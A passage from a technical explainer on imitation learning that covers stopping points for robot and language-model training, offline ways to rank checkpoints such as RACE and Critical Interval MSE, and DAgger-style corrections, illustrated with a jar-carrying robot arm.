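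The two measures diverge because a diffusion policy's loss doesn't compare its final action with the demonstrator's. To compute the loss, the training code takes a demonstrated action a and adds random noise ε, scaled by a noise level σ. The network sees the result, x = a + σε, and has to estimate ε. (Real systems also shrink a slightly, which doesn't affect the argument.) If the network in effect guesses that the original action was â, its estimate of the noise is (x − â)/σ, which is wrong by (a − â)/σ. The squared error is

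(a − â)² / σ²

and the loss averages this over many noise levels. Dividing by σ² makes a small miss very expensive when there is little noise. In use, the network has no demonstrated action to start from. It starts from pure noise and refines it in steps, and the action error is the distance from the final result to a.

Suppose the right move for the jar arm in some held-out situation is to lower the gripper by 10 cm, and consider two noise levels, 2 cm and 0.05 cm. Early in training, the network has learned only roughly where to move, so it predicts 11 cm at the high noise level and makes no correction at the low one. Late in training, it has memorised its recordings and pulls every input towards the nearest recorded move, which is 9.8 cm.

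| | Loss at σ = 2 cm | Loss at σ = 0.05 cm | Average loss | Action error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 0.25 | 1 | 0.63 | 1 cm |
| Late in training | 0.01 | 16 | 8.0 | 0.2 cm |

In this invented example, the loss grows about thirteenfold while the action error falls by 80%. Cowling attributes the real curves to this kind of memorisation. The same arithmetic applies to flow matching if σ is the share of noise in the mixture.

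A team training a diffusion policy should run the full refinement process on held-out situations and measure the error of the resulting actions. Cowling's robot tests used only final checkpoints, so they can't show whether success rises as action error falls during training.

### The lowest loss and no successes

A simulator makes that question much easier to investigate. Kripner and Straka (2026), in *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data*, fine-tuned π0.5 to move a chess king between two named squares, using a simulated version of the same model of arm. A script generated the demonstrations, with deliberately human-like variation in speed and aim. They trained policies on 100 to 10,000 demonstrations and tested each policy in 1,000 trials.

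With 100 demonstrations, the validation loss reached its minimum at about 2,000 updates, so early stopping would have picked a policy with a success rate of zero. By the end of training, the loss had more than doubled, but success had risen to 10%. No policy succeeded with fewer than about 4,000 updates, however many demonstrations it was trained on.

Action error was a better guide to when to stop, since it kept falling as success rose. A team that trained for as long as the error was falling would not have stopped too early. But the size of the error was a poor guide to success. At about 79,000 updates it was between 22 and 24 mm for all five dataset sizes, while success ranged from 8% to 48%. The king topples if the grasp is a few millimetres off, so a policy that missed by 22 mm when closing the gripper would almost never succeed. Most of the measured error is probably harmless variation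 in path and speed, which also differ between the script's own demonstrations. *RACE* (2026), a paper on choosing checkpoints, notes that when training removes deviations the policy could have recovered from, the loss falls but success does not rise.

### Cooling down before comparing

The learning rate sets how far each update moves the model's parameters. Kripner and Straka kept it constant in their main runs. From each saved checkpoint, they also started a branch with a cool-down, in which the rate fell to zero over the last tenth of the planned updates. With 10,000 demonstrations, one checkpoint succeeded in 29% of trials before its cool-down and 60% after it.

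Lowering the learning rate accounts for only some of those 31 points, because the branch also trained for longer. The main run reached 49% after the same number of updates at a constant learning rate, so the cool-down was worth about 11 points at equal training. The other 20 seem to come from comparing against an earlier checkpoint that was at a low point in a success rate that rose and fell during training. The exact split is uncertain because Kripner and Straka trained each configuration only once.

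At a constant learning rate, each new batch of examples keeps changing the parameters, and long rollouts magnify the effect. If the jar arm has a 0.5% chance of a fatal mistake at each of its 100 decisions, it completes 61% of its rollouts. At 1.2%, it completes 30%. This increase of 0.7 percentage points per decision halves the success rate but could easily go unnoticed on a training curve.

*Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise* (2023) reports similar swings in simulated agents trained by behaviour cloning, and finds that averaging the parameters over recent updates steadies the agents. In the chess study, averaging reached 57%, close to the 60% from cooling down the learning rate. Averaging may add little if the learning rate has already been cooled down. Cowling's trimmed diffusion policies, whose learning rate fell to zero by the end of training, did no better on the robot with averaging.

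Differences between checkpoints saved before the learning-rate cooldown are partly noise, so a developer who stops at the first fall in success rate may be stopping at a temporary dip.

### Language models trained past the minimum

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers written by hired labellers, the first stage in making InstructGPT. Validation loss began to rise after one epoch, but the researchers trained for 16 epochs because longer training improved both human ratings and the scores from a reward model, a second model trained to predict human preferences. They used the reward model's score to choose the final version.

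Log loss can rise in this way because it depends on how confident the model is, as well as on which word it ranks first. Suppose an early checkpoint ranks the right word first in 80 of 100 held-out cases, giving it a probability of 0.6, and gives the right word a probability of 0.2 in the other 20. Its average loss is 0.73. A later checkpoint ranks the right word first in 85 cases, giving it a probability of 0.95, but gives it only 0.001 in the other 15. Its average loss is 1.08, even though its first choice is right more often. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) offers a similar explanation for models that kept improving on multiple-choice tests after their validation loss began to rise, though in pretraining rather than fine-tuning. The later checkpoint in the example still has a weaker guarantee, because the bound on forbidden acts depends on the policy's excess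 log loss.

Long answers give a policy more chances to go wrong, and repeating the training data seems to help. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) trained a model on long worked solutions, always for 51,200 updates. One pass through 51,200 examples gave an average accuracy of 17% on three mathematics and science tests. Thirty-two passes through 1,600 examples gave 39%, even though validation loss rose with more passes. Part of the gain came from fixing a failure to finish answers, which is much like the arm that never starts. Models trained for one pass finished only 24% of their answers, while those trained for 32 passes finished about 89%. The marker that ends an answer is one token among thousands, so a model can be bad at producing it with little effect on the average loss.

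Kopiczko and colleagues suggest stopping when the model predicts nearly every token of its training data correctly. Training past that point can make the model worse. Their smallest model peaked at 29% after eight passes through the data and fell to 12% after 128. But they fixed the number of updates, so more passes meant fewer distinct examples, and the smaller dataset may partly explain the fall. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) found that accuracy levelled off after five or six passes. It suggests that repetition helps with the distribution shift that arises when a model continues its own text.

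Extra epochs can also damage abilities that the main test doesn't measure. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) fine-tuned models on four business tasks for one, two, four and eight epochs. With 5,000 examples, validation loss reached its minimum by about two epochs and then rose, while the task score held steady or improved. The extra training often made the models worse at following general instructions. In one customer-support model, accuracy on a test of this ability fell from 73% after two epochs to 34% after eight. O'Neill and colleagues therefore recommend about two epochs. Their task scores may also be somewhat inflated for longer training, because the graders that produced them had also been used to refine the training examples.

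Their results also include the best evidence for using loss as a guide. When they varied only the learning rate and batch size, keeping the model, dataset and fine-tuning method fixed, lower loss generally went with better task scores (correlations from −0.38 to −0.88). Loss is therefore a reasonable way to choose those two settings, even though it was a poor way to choose the number of epochs.

Validation loss can also fall while a model gets worse at its task. *Where Do Test-Time Scaling and Training Fall Short in Individual Stance Prediction?* (2026) describes a model trained on people's comments and labels for the position each person took. Validation loss fell from 4.35 to 2.51 in one epoch, but the trained model identified people's positions correctly 19.5% of the time, compared with 27.8% for the original model.

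The best stopping point also depends on whether the policy will go on to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own outputs. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) found that models with high held-out loss gained less from later reinforcement learning. *SignalReasoner* (2026) likewise found that a checkpoint from well past the minimum held-out loss was a worse starting point for reinforcement learning than an earlier one. Neither result is a reason to stop early if the team plans to freeze the policy immediately.

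### Choosing by use

Two teams in 2026 chose checkpoints by testing them on the task they were trained for. In *AdaTutor*, Ambati, Srivastava and Chaturvedi (2026) fine-tuned a language model to tutor students in mathematics and science. The demonstrations came from the original model, which wrote a response in each of six teaching styles, and the team kept the response that helped simulated students most. They then ran saved checkpoints through five-turn tutoring sessions. The best checkpoint led to a correct answer in 91.9% of mathematics cases, compared with 88.6% for the checkpoint with the lowest loss.

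With 297 cases, that is a difference of ten cases. Elsewhere the paper gives 90.2% for the chosen configuration at its lowest loss, which would reduce the difference to five. The winner's score is probably also slightly too high, because the team used the same cases to select it. So the result only slightly favours choosing by performance in use.

Shi and Chen (2026), in *Paritok-4B*, trained a small model to copy how a larger one, gpt-4.1-mini, shortens the files and tool outputs that coding agents read. They compared the last five checkpoints on text from unfamiliar software projects instead of stopping on loss. The final checkpoint matched the larger model's wording most closely but shortened the text least. The checkpoint from step 2,200 did slightly better than the rest on the overall metrics, but they released the one from step 2,000 because it alone passed all four of their tests on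 real workloads. They regard the checkpoints from steps 2,000 to 2,400 as nearly equivalent, so the practical tests mostly broke a tie.

### A stopping procedure

For the jar arm, a workable procedure would be:

1. Trim the idle time from the start of each recording, unless waiting is part of the task.
2. Train at a constant learning rate and save checkpoints as the number of updates doubles, for example on the way to 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000.
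3. At each checkpoint, plot the training loss, the held-out loss and the held-out error of the actions the arm would carry out. Measure the action error over the same number of steps every time.
4. Branch off at 90% of each budget and lower the learning rate to zero over the remaining 10%.
5. Run the cooled policies on the arm or in a simulator, and plot how often they start and how often they succeed.
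6. Stop when doubling the training no longer raises success by more than chance could explain.

Branching three cool-downs from one main run takes 86,000 updates, with 72,000 for the main run and 14,000 for the cool-downs combined. Three separate runs would need 140,000. The smaller the difference the team wants to detect, the more rollouts each policy needs.

If the team can run only a few rollouts, it has to rely more on action error. A falling error is a good reason to continue training, but a flat one is only a moderate reason to stop. Cowling cites an experiment in which ACT's success in simulation rose by more than 15% while its validation loss changed by 2%. A curve can also flatten because the learning rate has nearly reached zero, which is another reason to look for the plateau at a constant rate. In Cowling's study, ACT trained at a constant rate came within 2% of its final action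 error 20% to 40% of the way through training.

When both success and action error are flat, more demonstrations will probably help more than further training. In Cowling's experiment, increasing the demonstrations from 12 to 200 cut action error by 31% to 40% in every family, while training ten times longer on 12 demonstrations cut it by at most 4%. But larger datasets need longer training. Diffusion Policy was still improving at the end of its runs on 100 and 200 demonstrations.

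The loss curves are still worth plotting because they are an easy way to find broken runs. A wrong list of recordings or a faulty training setup can push a run's loss far from that of similar runs. In the main set of fine-tuning runs by O'Neill and colleagues, every run whose validation loss ended well above its own minimum had used the highest learning rate they tried. A rise like that within a single epoch is a reason to lower the rate and start again, but a slow rise over many epochs is a reason to keep training if action error is still falling.

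## Shortlisting checkpoints without running them

Rollouts are the best evidence for choosing between checkpoints, but they are slow. If the jar arm's training run leaves twelve checkpoints and each gets 50 rollouts, somebody has to reset the bench 600 times and clean up any broken glass. Some of the weaker checkpoints may also swing the arm in ways that endanger people nearby. It would help to discard most of the twelve using only recorded demonstrations.

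The two obvious shortcuts do badly. *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (2021) reports simulated tests of every checkpoint in its training runs, which show how much each shortcut costs. Taking the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, or simply the last one, lost between 10% and 100% of the best checkpoint's success rate. A loss of 100% means that the chosen policy never succeeded. (The true losses are probably a little smaller, because the checkpoint that comes top in 50 rollouts has usually also been lucky.)

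### How an average hides a fatal mistake

Suppose the gripper has to close within 10 mm of the jar's centre. Over 100 decisions, checkpoint A is 1 mm away from the demonstrator's action 99 times and 20 mm away once, just as the gripper closes. Checkpoint B is 3 mm away every time.

| | Mean error | Mean squared error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint A | 1.19 mm | 4.99 mm² | Knocks the jar over |
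| Checkpoint B | 3 mm | 9 mm² | Delivers the jar |

The team would pick A using either average. Squaring gives large errors more weight, so if A had missed by 50 mm, it would have had the higher mean squared error. But in a recording ten times as long, that miss would be averaged with enough small errors that A would again have the lower mean squared error.

The recording also doesn't change in response to A's actions. After an action that would have knocked the jar over, the next frame still shows the jar upright, so A's measured errors stay small in situations it would never have reached.

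*On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) describes 45 driving models trained in a simulator. Two had similar steering errors on recorded driving, but one crashed in every trial and the other completed most trials. The model that crashed had made one brief, large steering error in a turn. Across the better half of the models, the correlation between low squared steering error and high success was only 0.39, where 1 is perfect agreement.

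Codevilla and colleagues raised the correlation to 0.64 by counting how often the error exceeded a tenth of the demonstrator's steering angle. In 12 comparisons between models, this count identified the best driver 10 times, while squared error did so 6 times. They also added images from cameras pointing 30 degrees to the left and right to the recordings. These images show roughly the view from a car that has veered off course, and with them the correlation for plain squared error reached 0.77. The jar arm's team could get a similar benefit by recording some held-out demonstrations in which the operator starts with the gripper badly placed and corrects it.

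### A tolerance for every step

Kim, Nah and Lee's scoring method, *RACE*, deals with both problems: harmless errors cost nothing, and a serious mistake reduces the credit for everything after it. It needs only held-out recordings of successful runs, and works as follows:

1. For each recorded moment, find the most similar moments in the recordings, judged by the camera image and the robot's position. Measure how much the actions taken at those moments differ from one another. A chosen quantile of the differences becomes the tolerance, η. It is tight where successful runs agree, as in placing an object, and loose where they vary, as in moving through open space.
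2. Measure the distance δ between the policy's action and the recorded one. If δ is within η, the step scores 1. Otherwise it scores exp(−(δ/η − 1)), so an error of twice the tolerance scores 0.37 and one of three times the tolerance scores 0.14.
3. Multiply each step's score by all the earlier ones to get a running product.
4. Average the running product over the steps of each recording, then over all recordings.

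Here is a five-step version of the jar task, with distances in millimetres:

| Step | Tolerance | A's error | A's score | A's running product | B's error | B's score | B's running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approach | 40 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| Approach | 40 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| Grasp | 5 | 15 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Lift | 20 | 4 | 1 | 0.14 | 15 | 1 | 1 |
| Place | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.14 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
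| **Average** | | **6.2** | **0.83** | **0.48** | **12.6** | **1** | **1** |

A has half the average error of B, but RACE gives A 0.48 and B a perfect 1. Averaging the step scores without multiplying them would have given A 0.83.

The full method scores parts of the action separately, such as position and rotation, and combines the scores with a formula that gives slightly more weight to the worst. If a policy gets six of seven joints right and one completely wrong, the step still scores 0.78, so a single bad joint has to stay wrong for several steps before the total falls far.

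Kim, Nah and Lee tested the idea on a box-closing task by adding noise to a working policy, either a little throughout the task or more only while the robot was aligning the lid. Mean squared error changed by almost the same amount in both cases (2.46% and 2.47%), but success fell by 4 percentage points with the noise spread out and by 40 with the noise during lid alignment. RACE's score fell by 1% and 53%, respectively.

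Most of the benefit seems to come from the tolerances. On four simulated tasks, removing them cut the rank correlation with success from 0.76 to 0.31, while replacing the running product with a plain average cut it to 0.63.

### How well RACE ranks checkpoints

The main comparison covers eight simulated two-arm tasks, with ten training runs per task and twelve checkpoints per run. Kim, Nah and Lee ran each checkpoint 200 times to measure its success rate. They compared RACE with validation loss, mean squared error and the off-manifold norm, a metric from *Much Ado About Noising* (2025).

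The off-manifold norm measures the part of a predicted action that no weighted combination of the demonstrator's actions in similar states can reproduce. It is the smallest value of ‖a − Ac‖ over all weights c, where a is the predicted action and the columns of A are the demonstrator's actions in the k most similar recorded states. The norm doesn't penalize harmless variety, but it can also miss serious errors, because the weights can be any size. If every nearby demonstration moves the gripper 2 cm to the left, a policy that moves it 20 cm to the left gets a perfect score of zero.

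The rank correlations below are averages over the eight tasks, with +1 for a perfect ranking:

| Recordings used for scoring | RACE | Validation loss | Mean squared error | Off-manifold norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out demonstrations | 0.83 | 0.52 | −0.22 | 0.60 |
| Another policy's successful rollouts | 0.79 | −0.10 | −0.06 | 0.53 |
| The same policy's successes with added noise | 0.78 | −0.47 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

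RACE's correlation hardly changes with the source of the recordings, while validation loss goes from moderately useful to misleading. This matters for teams that used all their clean demonstrations in training and have only old rollouts left for scoring. The middle row may be unreliable, though, because the detailed results for RACE and the off-manifold norm are identical to three decimal places on all six measures for two of the eight tasks, which looks like a copying error.

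The average correlation of 0.52 for validation loss on held-out demonstrations also combines very different results. On six tasks the correlation was between 0.77 and 0.97, and on three of those validation loss beat RACE or came within 0.01 of it. On the other two tasks its correlation was −0.40 and −0.89, while RACE's lowest was 0.59. So RACE's main advantage on clean demonstrations is that it avoids these negative correlations, which is valuable because a team with no rollouts can't tell whether validation loss will work on its task.

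These results used settings tuned to each task, such as how many similar moments to compare. With the same settings for every task, RACE's average correlation across the three kinds of recording fell from 0.80 to 0.69. The lower figure is probably a better guide to what a team would get on a new task, and it is still higher than the off-manifold norm's average of about 0.48.

Kim, Nah and Lee ran 60 checkpoints 30 times each on a real arm, with two types of policy and three tasks for each type. With a diffusion policy, validation loss and squared error tended to rank checkpoints backwards, while RACE's rankings agreed with success rates on all three tasks. With π0.5, those two measures were moderately useful, but RACE still did better. These tests also used settings chosen for each task.

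### Scoring only the critical moments

A simpler remedy is to ignore the parts of a recording where precision doesn't matter. *Critical Interval MSE* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses an AI model to mark the segments of each held-out recording where accuracy decides the outcome, such as when the robot makes contact, grasps an object or aligns it with its target, and computes squared error only within those segments. It also smooths the predicted actions as the robot does in operation, and allows them to come slightly early or late.

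They tested this on 27 simulated policies that differed in architecture, training data, training time and other choices. Ordinary squared error had a rank correlation of 0.61 with success, where +1 is perfect. Restricting it to the critical segments raised the correlation to 0.78, and the full method reached 0.87. The full method picked the best policy, which succeeded 42.5 percentage points more often than the one with the lowest ordinary error.

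Much of the benefit came from comparing policies trained in different ways. Ordinary error ranked five policies trained on different amounts of data almost exactly backwards (−0.90), while the new score ranked them fairly well (0.70). But both scores perfectly ranked five checkpoints saved at different points in training, so the experiment provides no evidence that critical segments help with choosing a checkpoint from a single run. Success rose steadily enough across those checkpoints for ordinary error to track it, unlike in most of the runs in the RACE study.

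The tests on a real arm are weaker evidence because each correlation covers only four policies, and four policies fall into the right order by chance one time in 24. On pouring water and arranging a computer mouse, the new score ranked the policies perfectly in three of four settings, and ordinary error did so in one. Results were erratic on the other two tasks, folding a towel and unplugging a cable, where different people had recorded the training and held-out demonstrations. In one setting, both scores ranked the policies partly backwards. If one operator grips jars near the neck and another near the base, a policy trained on the first operator's recordings will have a large error on the second's, however well it works. The jar arm's team should therefore have the same people record both sets.

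Neither method helps much in judging whether the arm might hit someone. If it did, it would probably be while carrying a jar across the room. Critical Interval MSE leaves out that part of the recording, and RACE sets its loosest tolerances there because successful runs take many different paths. Both methods can help find a checkpoint that drops fewer jars, but that checkpoint might still hit people more often.

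### What recordings can't reveal

Abbas, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *From Teleoperation to Long-Horizon Dexterity*, searched more widely for a useful offline measure. They trained 281 policies to grasp a network cable and plug it in with a five-fingered hand, and ran about 1,700 trials on the real robot. They then checked 67 measures against the results, though not RACE or Critical Interval MSE. With that many measures, about three would pass a 5% significance test by chance, so they corrected for this.

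Only five measures passed, and only among 21 checkpoints of one type of policy. All five described how smooth and direct the predicted motion was, and their correlations with successful insertion had absolute values between 0.70 and 0.80. Validation loss had almost no correlation with success in the same group. Because an arm that never moves is perfectly smooth, and Cowling's arms often stayed at rest, a team using the smoothness measures would need to check separately that the arm starts moving.

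No measure predicted whether the hand would pick up the cable. Abbas and colleagues suggest that failed pickups begin to go wrong at first contact, which a recording cannot reproduce.

To see such failures, a team has to run the policy, but it may not need to judge whether each run succeeded. Hussenot, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning*, trained more than 10,000 agents on nine simulated tasks to find ways to choose training settings when no reward is available. The best method directly compared the states a policy reached with those in the demonstrations, that is, D(π) with D(π*). Choosing the training method and settings this way gave policies that scored about as well as the demonstrator. Action error, the only method they tried that needed no rollouts, did worse. Comparing states is a good option for a team with a simulator but no reliable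 way to score success. However, the simulated policies received exact positions and speeds, and a team using camera images would first have to convert them into numbers suitable for comparison.

### Language models that get several attempts

A language model can often answer the same question several times, and a program or a person can then keep the best answer. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, show that this changes which checkpoint is best. They define a checkpoint's coverage profile as

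Cov_N = P[ π*(y | x) / π(y | x) ≥ N ]

where x is a question and y is an answer drawn from the demonstrator, π*. This is the share of the demonstrator's answers that the checkpoint makes at least N times less likely than the demonstrator does, so lower is better. Cross-entropy, the held-out log loss added up over a whole answer, depends on the average of the logarithm of the same ratio. An average can look good even when a few of the ratios are enormous.

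Suppose each question has one right answer, which the demonstrator always gives. An "even" checkpoint gives that answer 37% of the time on every question. An "uneven" checkpoint always gives it on 90% of questions and almost never on the other 10%.

| | Even checkpoint | Uneven checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the right answer, 90% of questions | 37% | 100% |
| Chance of the right answer, other 10% | 37% | 0.25% |
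| Average excess log loss per answer | 1.0 nats | 0.6 nats |
| Cov_N at N = 10 | 0% | 10% |
| Questions solved with one attempt | 37% | 90% |
| Questions solved within ten attempts | 99% | 90% |

The uneven checkpoint has the better cross-entropy, and it is the right choice if the model answers once. With ten attempts and a reliable way to recognise the right answer, the even checkpoint is better. Chen and colleagues saw a similar conflict when they trained models on a graph reasoning task. The excess log loss kept falling, but coverage could get worse, and coverage better predicted success when the model had many attempts.

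Calculating the coverage profile directly requires the demonstrator's probabilities, which are unknown for human writers. Chen and colleagues therefore compare the checkpoints in a tournament. For each pair, they measure the share of held-out answers to which the rival gives at least N times as much probability. A checkpoint's score is its highest share against any rival, and the lowest score wins. In the example with N = 10, the even checkpoint gives the right answer about 150 times as much probability as the uneven one does on the hard questions, so the uneven one scores 10%. The uneven checkpoint never gives an answer more than 2.7 times as much probability as the even one does, so the even one scores zero and wins.

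The tournament takes little compute, because each checkpoint has to process the held-out answers only once. Chen and colleagues prove that the winner's coverage is close to that of the best candidate, though measured at a larger N and with error terms that shrink as N and the number of held-out answers grow. Unlike the usual guarantees for log loss, this doesn't require any candidate to match the demonstrator exactly. But the tournament is unsuitable for a policy that gets only one attempt, such as the jar arm, which can't make ten deliveries and keep the best.

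### Why a good score is not a success rate

None of these scores estimates how often a policy will succeed. Kim, Nah and Lee describe RACE as a relative ranking and recommend testing the selected checkpoints on the robot.

Under the RACE formula, a checkpoint's score can diverge widely from its success rate. Suppose one checkpoint always misses the shelf by three times the tolerance at the last of the five steps. It scores 0.83 but never delivers a jar. Another makes an equally large, fatal error at the first step in half of the recordings and no serious errors in the rest, so it delivers half its jars but scores only 0.57. RACE would rank the first checkpoint higher because it fails later in the task.

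An offline measure can be used to predict a policy's success rate, but this requires rollouts of other policies. *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor* (2026) gives an example from a task in which a robot moves a can. The measure is how strongly a policy's predicted actions respond, on recordings, to an error in the robot's reading of its own position. Across 16 diffusion policies, it had a rank correlation of 0.93 with success. The policies that looked most robust to such errors on recordings were the most fragile in use. A curve fitted to the rollouts of some policies could predict the success of others without running them. The result covers one kind of policy on one task, and there is no reason to expect the same curve to work for a different arm or object.

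For the jar arm, the team could reasonably use RACE to pick the five highest-scoring checkpoints and run only those, which would save 350 of the 600 rollouts. In the simulated tests on held-out demonstrations, the top five included the best checkpoint in 95% of training runs, compared with 42% for five chosen at random. Those tests used settings tuned to each task, so the team will probably miss the best checkpoint somewhat more often.

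## When to stop asking the demonstrator for corrections

Choosing a different checkpoint can't give the jar arm a skill that its recordings lack. If the operator never tipped a jar, none of the checkpoints were trained on what to do with a tipped one. The usual remedy is to let the arm make mistakes and have the operator show what to do next. This takes the operator's time, and the team has to stop collecting corrections before it can freeze the policy.

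### How DAgger collects corrections

DAgger (short for dataset aggregation) trains a sequence of policies. In the simplest version, which Ross and colleagues say often works best, the steps are:

1. Record the demonstrator doing the task, and train a first policy on the recordings.
2. Run the current policy by itself.
3. Have the demonstrator label every situation it reached with the action they would have taken there.
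4. Add these labels to all the earlier data, and train a new policy on everything.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a set number of rounds.
6. Return the policy that does best in validation.

The labels in step 3 don't change the rollout. If the arm knocks a jar over, the jar stays down, and the operator's labels show how to deal with it.

Ross and colleagues first tested DAgger in a racing game, where a simple linear controller steered a kart around a track floating in space. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 labelled images. Behaviour cloning did not improve with more laps, because the demonstrator's laps were nearly all alike. DAgger's policy almost never fell off the track after 5 rounds, and never did after 15.

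Stopping after a fixed number of rounds can end training too early. In DAgger's *Super Mario Bros.* experiment, the demonstrator was a planning program that could read the game's internal state. It always jumped well before an obstacle, so the cloned policy often got stuck right up against one. DAgger's early policies got stuck too, but the demonstrator then supplied labels for getting out. After 20 rounds, Mario travelled about 2,980 units per stage, out of roughly 4,250. Letting the demonstrator make half the decisions in the second round, a quarter in the third and so on raised the distance slightly, to 3,030. When the demonstrator's share shrank by only a tenth per round, the policy was still improving after 20 rounds.

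DAgger's gain was small in a third test, reading handwritten words one letter at a time. It got 85.5% of letters right, compared with 83.6% for ordinary training. A wrong letter affects only one input to the next prediction, so there was little compounding error to remove.

### How much one wrong action can cost

The benefit of corrections depends on recoverability. Let u be the largest extra penalty that one wrong action can cause if the demonstrator then takes over and finishes the rollout. Let d be the fraction of decisions on which the policy and demonstrator differ, measured in the situations that the policy itself reaches. Ross and colleagues prove that

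extra penalty per rollout ≤ uHd

This bound comes from comparing rollouts in which the policy makes the first t decisions and the demonstrator makes the rest, with t going from 0 (all demonstrator) to H (all policy). Raising t by one gives the policy one more decision. If the demonstrator would have chosen the same action, the penalty stays the same. Otherwise it rises by at most u, because the demonstrator makes every later decision. Each increase in t therefore adds at most u times the chance of a disagreement at that decision, and summing over all H decisions gives the bound uHd.

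Suppose the jar arm disagrees with its operator on 0.1% of its own decisions, and each wasted decision has a penalty of 1. If the operator could undo any mistake within three decisions, u is 3 and the bound is 0.3 wasted decisions per rollout. If a mistake can smash the jar at the start, u is 100 and the bound is 10, which equals the quadratic bound for a held-out error of 0.1%.

Because u is a maximum, a single irreversible action can set it to 100. The same argument gives a better estimate if the team weights each mistake by the number of decisions it loses. If 95% of mistakes lose at most 3 decisions and the other 5%, which are irreversible, lose at most 100, the bound is 0.79, and the irreversible mistakes account for almost two-thirds of it. The operator's time is best spent on the situations that lead to those mistakes.

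The bound cannot rule out blows to people. If the penalty for a blow is 1, u is also 1, because nobody can undo a blow. The bound then allows 0.1 blows per rollout, or 100,000 per million rollouts, while the arm's limit is one per million.

*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) considers policies that can't match the demonstrator exactly. If the demonstrator can recover from a mistake within k decisions, DAgger's error grows linearly with the horizon, at a rate proportional to k. If recovery is impossible, any algorithm's error can grow quadratically. *Of Moments and Matching* (2021) adds that errors in a single situation can be enough to cause this. To keep growth linear on such a task, the error rate would have to shrink as the horizon grows, so a task ten times as long would need a tenth of the error rate.

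### The policy to freeze may not be the last one

Ross and colleagues prove that, after enough rounds, at least one policy in the sequence will disagree with the demonstrator about as rarely as any single policy could across all the situations collected. This may not be the last policy, because the proof bounds only the average disagreement over all the rounds, and at least one policy must be no worse than the average. If the average over 20 rounds is 0.1%, the last policy could disagree 2% of the time while the other 19 never disagree. If mistakes are independent, a 2% rate would spoil about 87% of the jar arm's rollouts.

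The last step of the algorithm, choosing a policy by validation, is therefore essential. Validation has to use situations that each candidate reaches itself, because using the original held-out demonstrations would bring back the problem that DAgger was meant to solve.

Each round of the demonstrator's labels tests the policy that was run in that round, if the team compares the labels with the policy's actions before training on them. The newest policy has not been tested this way because nobody has run it yet. The team should run at least one more round with it before comparing it with the others.

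### When interaction brings no gain

Corrections can't help with situations that the policy never reaches while someone is labelling. Rajaraman and colleagues use this to prove that, in the worst case, a learner that can question the demonstrator during N rollouts does no better than one that receives N recordings. Both have the loss given earlier, about |S|H²/N. *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023) describes a later result that lowers DAgger's loss to about u|S|H/N if mistakes are recoverable.

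The horizon-free bound for log loss also weakens the case for interaction. Foster and colleagues give DAgger's guarantee as roughly uH · log|Π|/n. When each decision can earn a reward of up to 1 and the policy class contains the demonstrator, behaviour cloning with log loss has the same guarantee as DAgger with u = 1. However, *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) proves that one variant of DAgger needs no more data than behaviour cloning, even when mistakes are unrecoverable. Still, these results give little reason to expect a large gain from interaction when the demonstrator is reliable and the policy can represent them.

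### When the demonstrator makes random mistakes

Many more recordings may be needed if the demonstrator is noisy and the aim is to match what they would do without the noise. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) assumes that each of the demonstrator's decisions has a probability η of coming from a noise distribution instead of the intended policy. In the worst case, the number of recordings needed grows roughly as (1 − η)^(−H), where H is the number of decisions in the task. For the jar arm's 100 decisions, that is a factor of 2.7 if the operator slips on 1% of decisions, 169 at 5% and about 38,000 at 10%.

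These factors are so large because a slip in a recording changes everything after it. At a 10% slip rate, only about one recording in 38,000 is free of slips. With interactive labels, the learner's own action is carried out, so a slip spoils only one label. Sriraman and colleagues prove that the number of interactive rollouts needed grows at most as H², and need not grow with H at all if the intended policy is deterministic and the right action remains the most likely label despite the noise. *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) had already proved an exponential gap of this kind under stronger assumptions.

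This is consistent with the earlier results, in which the policy only has to match the demonstrator's actual performance, including mistakes. The theory also applies only to mistakes that vary from one label to the next, so collecting more labels won't remove an operator's bad habits from the data.

### On-policy distillation of language models

Sriraman and colleagues tested their theory with on-policy distillation, which applies DAgger's idea to language models. A student model writes an answer, and a teacher model gives its probabilities for the next token at each point in the student's text. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The experiment with a damaged teacher in the first section used on-policy distillation. In Sriraman and colleagues' variant, NAIL, the student always writes its most likely token, whereas the standard method samples tokens at random.

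In one task, a small model had to add 31 numbers and give the remainder after division by 7, writing out its intermediate steps. Behaviour cloning learned fastest from a clean teacher. In the noisy teacher's output, each token had a 20% chance of being replaced at random, and after the first error every later token was random. NAIL still reached perfect accuracy with the noisy teacher, while behaviour cloning and standard on-policy distillation learned nothing, even after more than a million interactions.

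The other task used school mathematics problems. The normal teacher answered 59.9% correctly, and every interactive method beat behaviour cloning by a wide margin. Sriraman and colleagues then made the teacher's choices so random that it answered none correctly, and only one of the two versions of NAIL learned anything from it. Standard on-policy distillation failed in both noisy tests, so interaction alone isn't enough to learn from a teacher this noisy. But the noise was extreme, and most human demonstrators are probably much closer to the teachers without added noise.

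The stopping decision is much easier with a teacher model than with a human operator. A model does not tire, and its labels take only computing time. Developers can also read its probabilities, which lets them directly measure its disagreement with the student on the student's own text.

### Corrections or more demonstrations?

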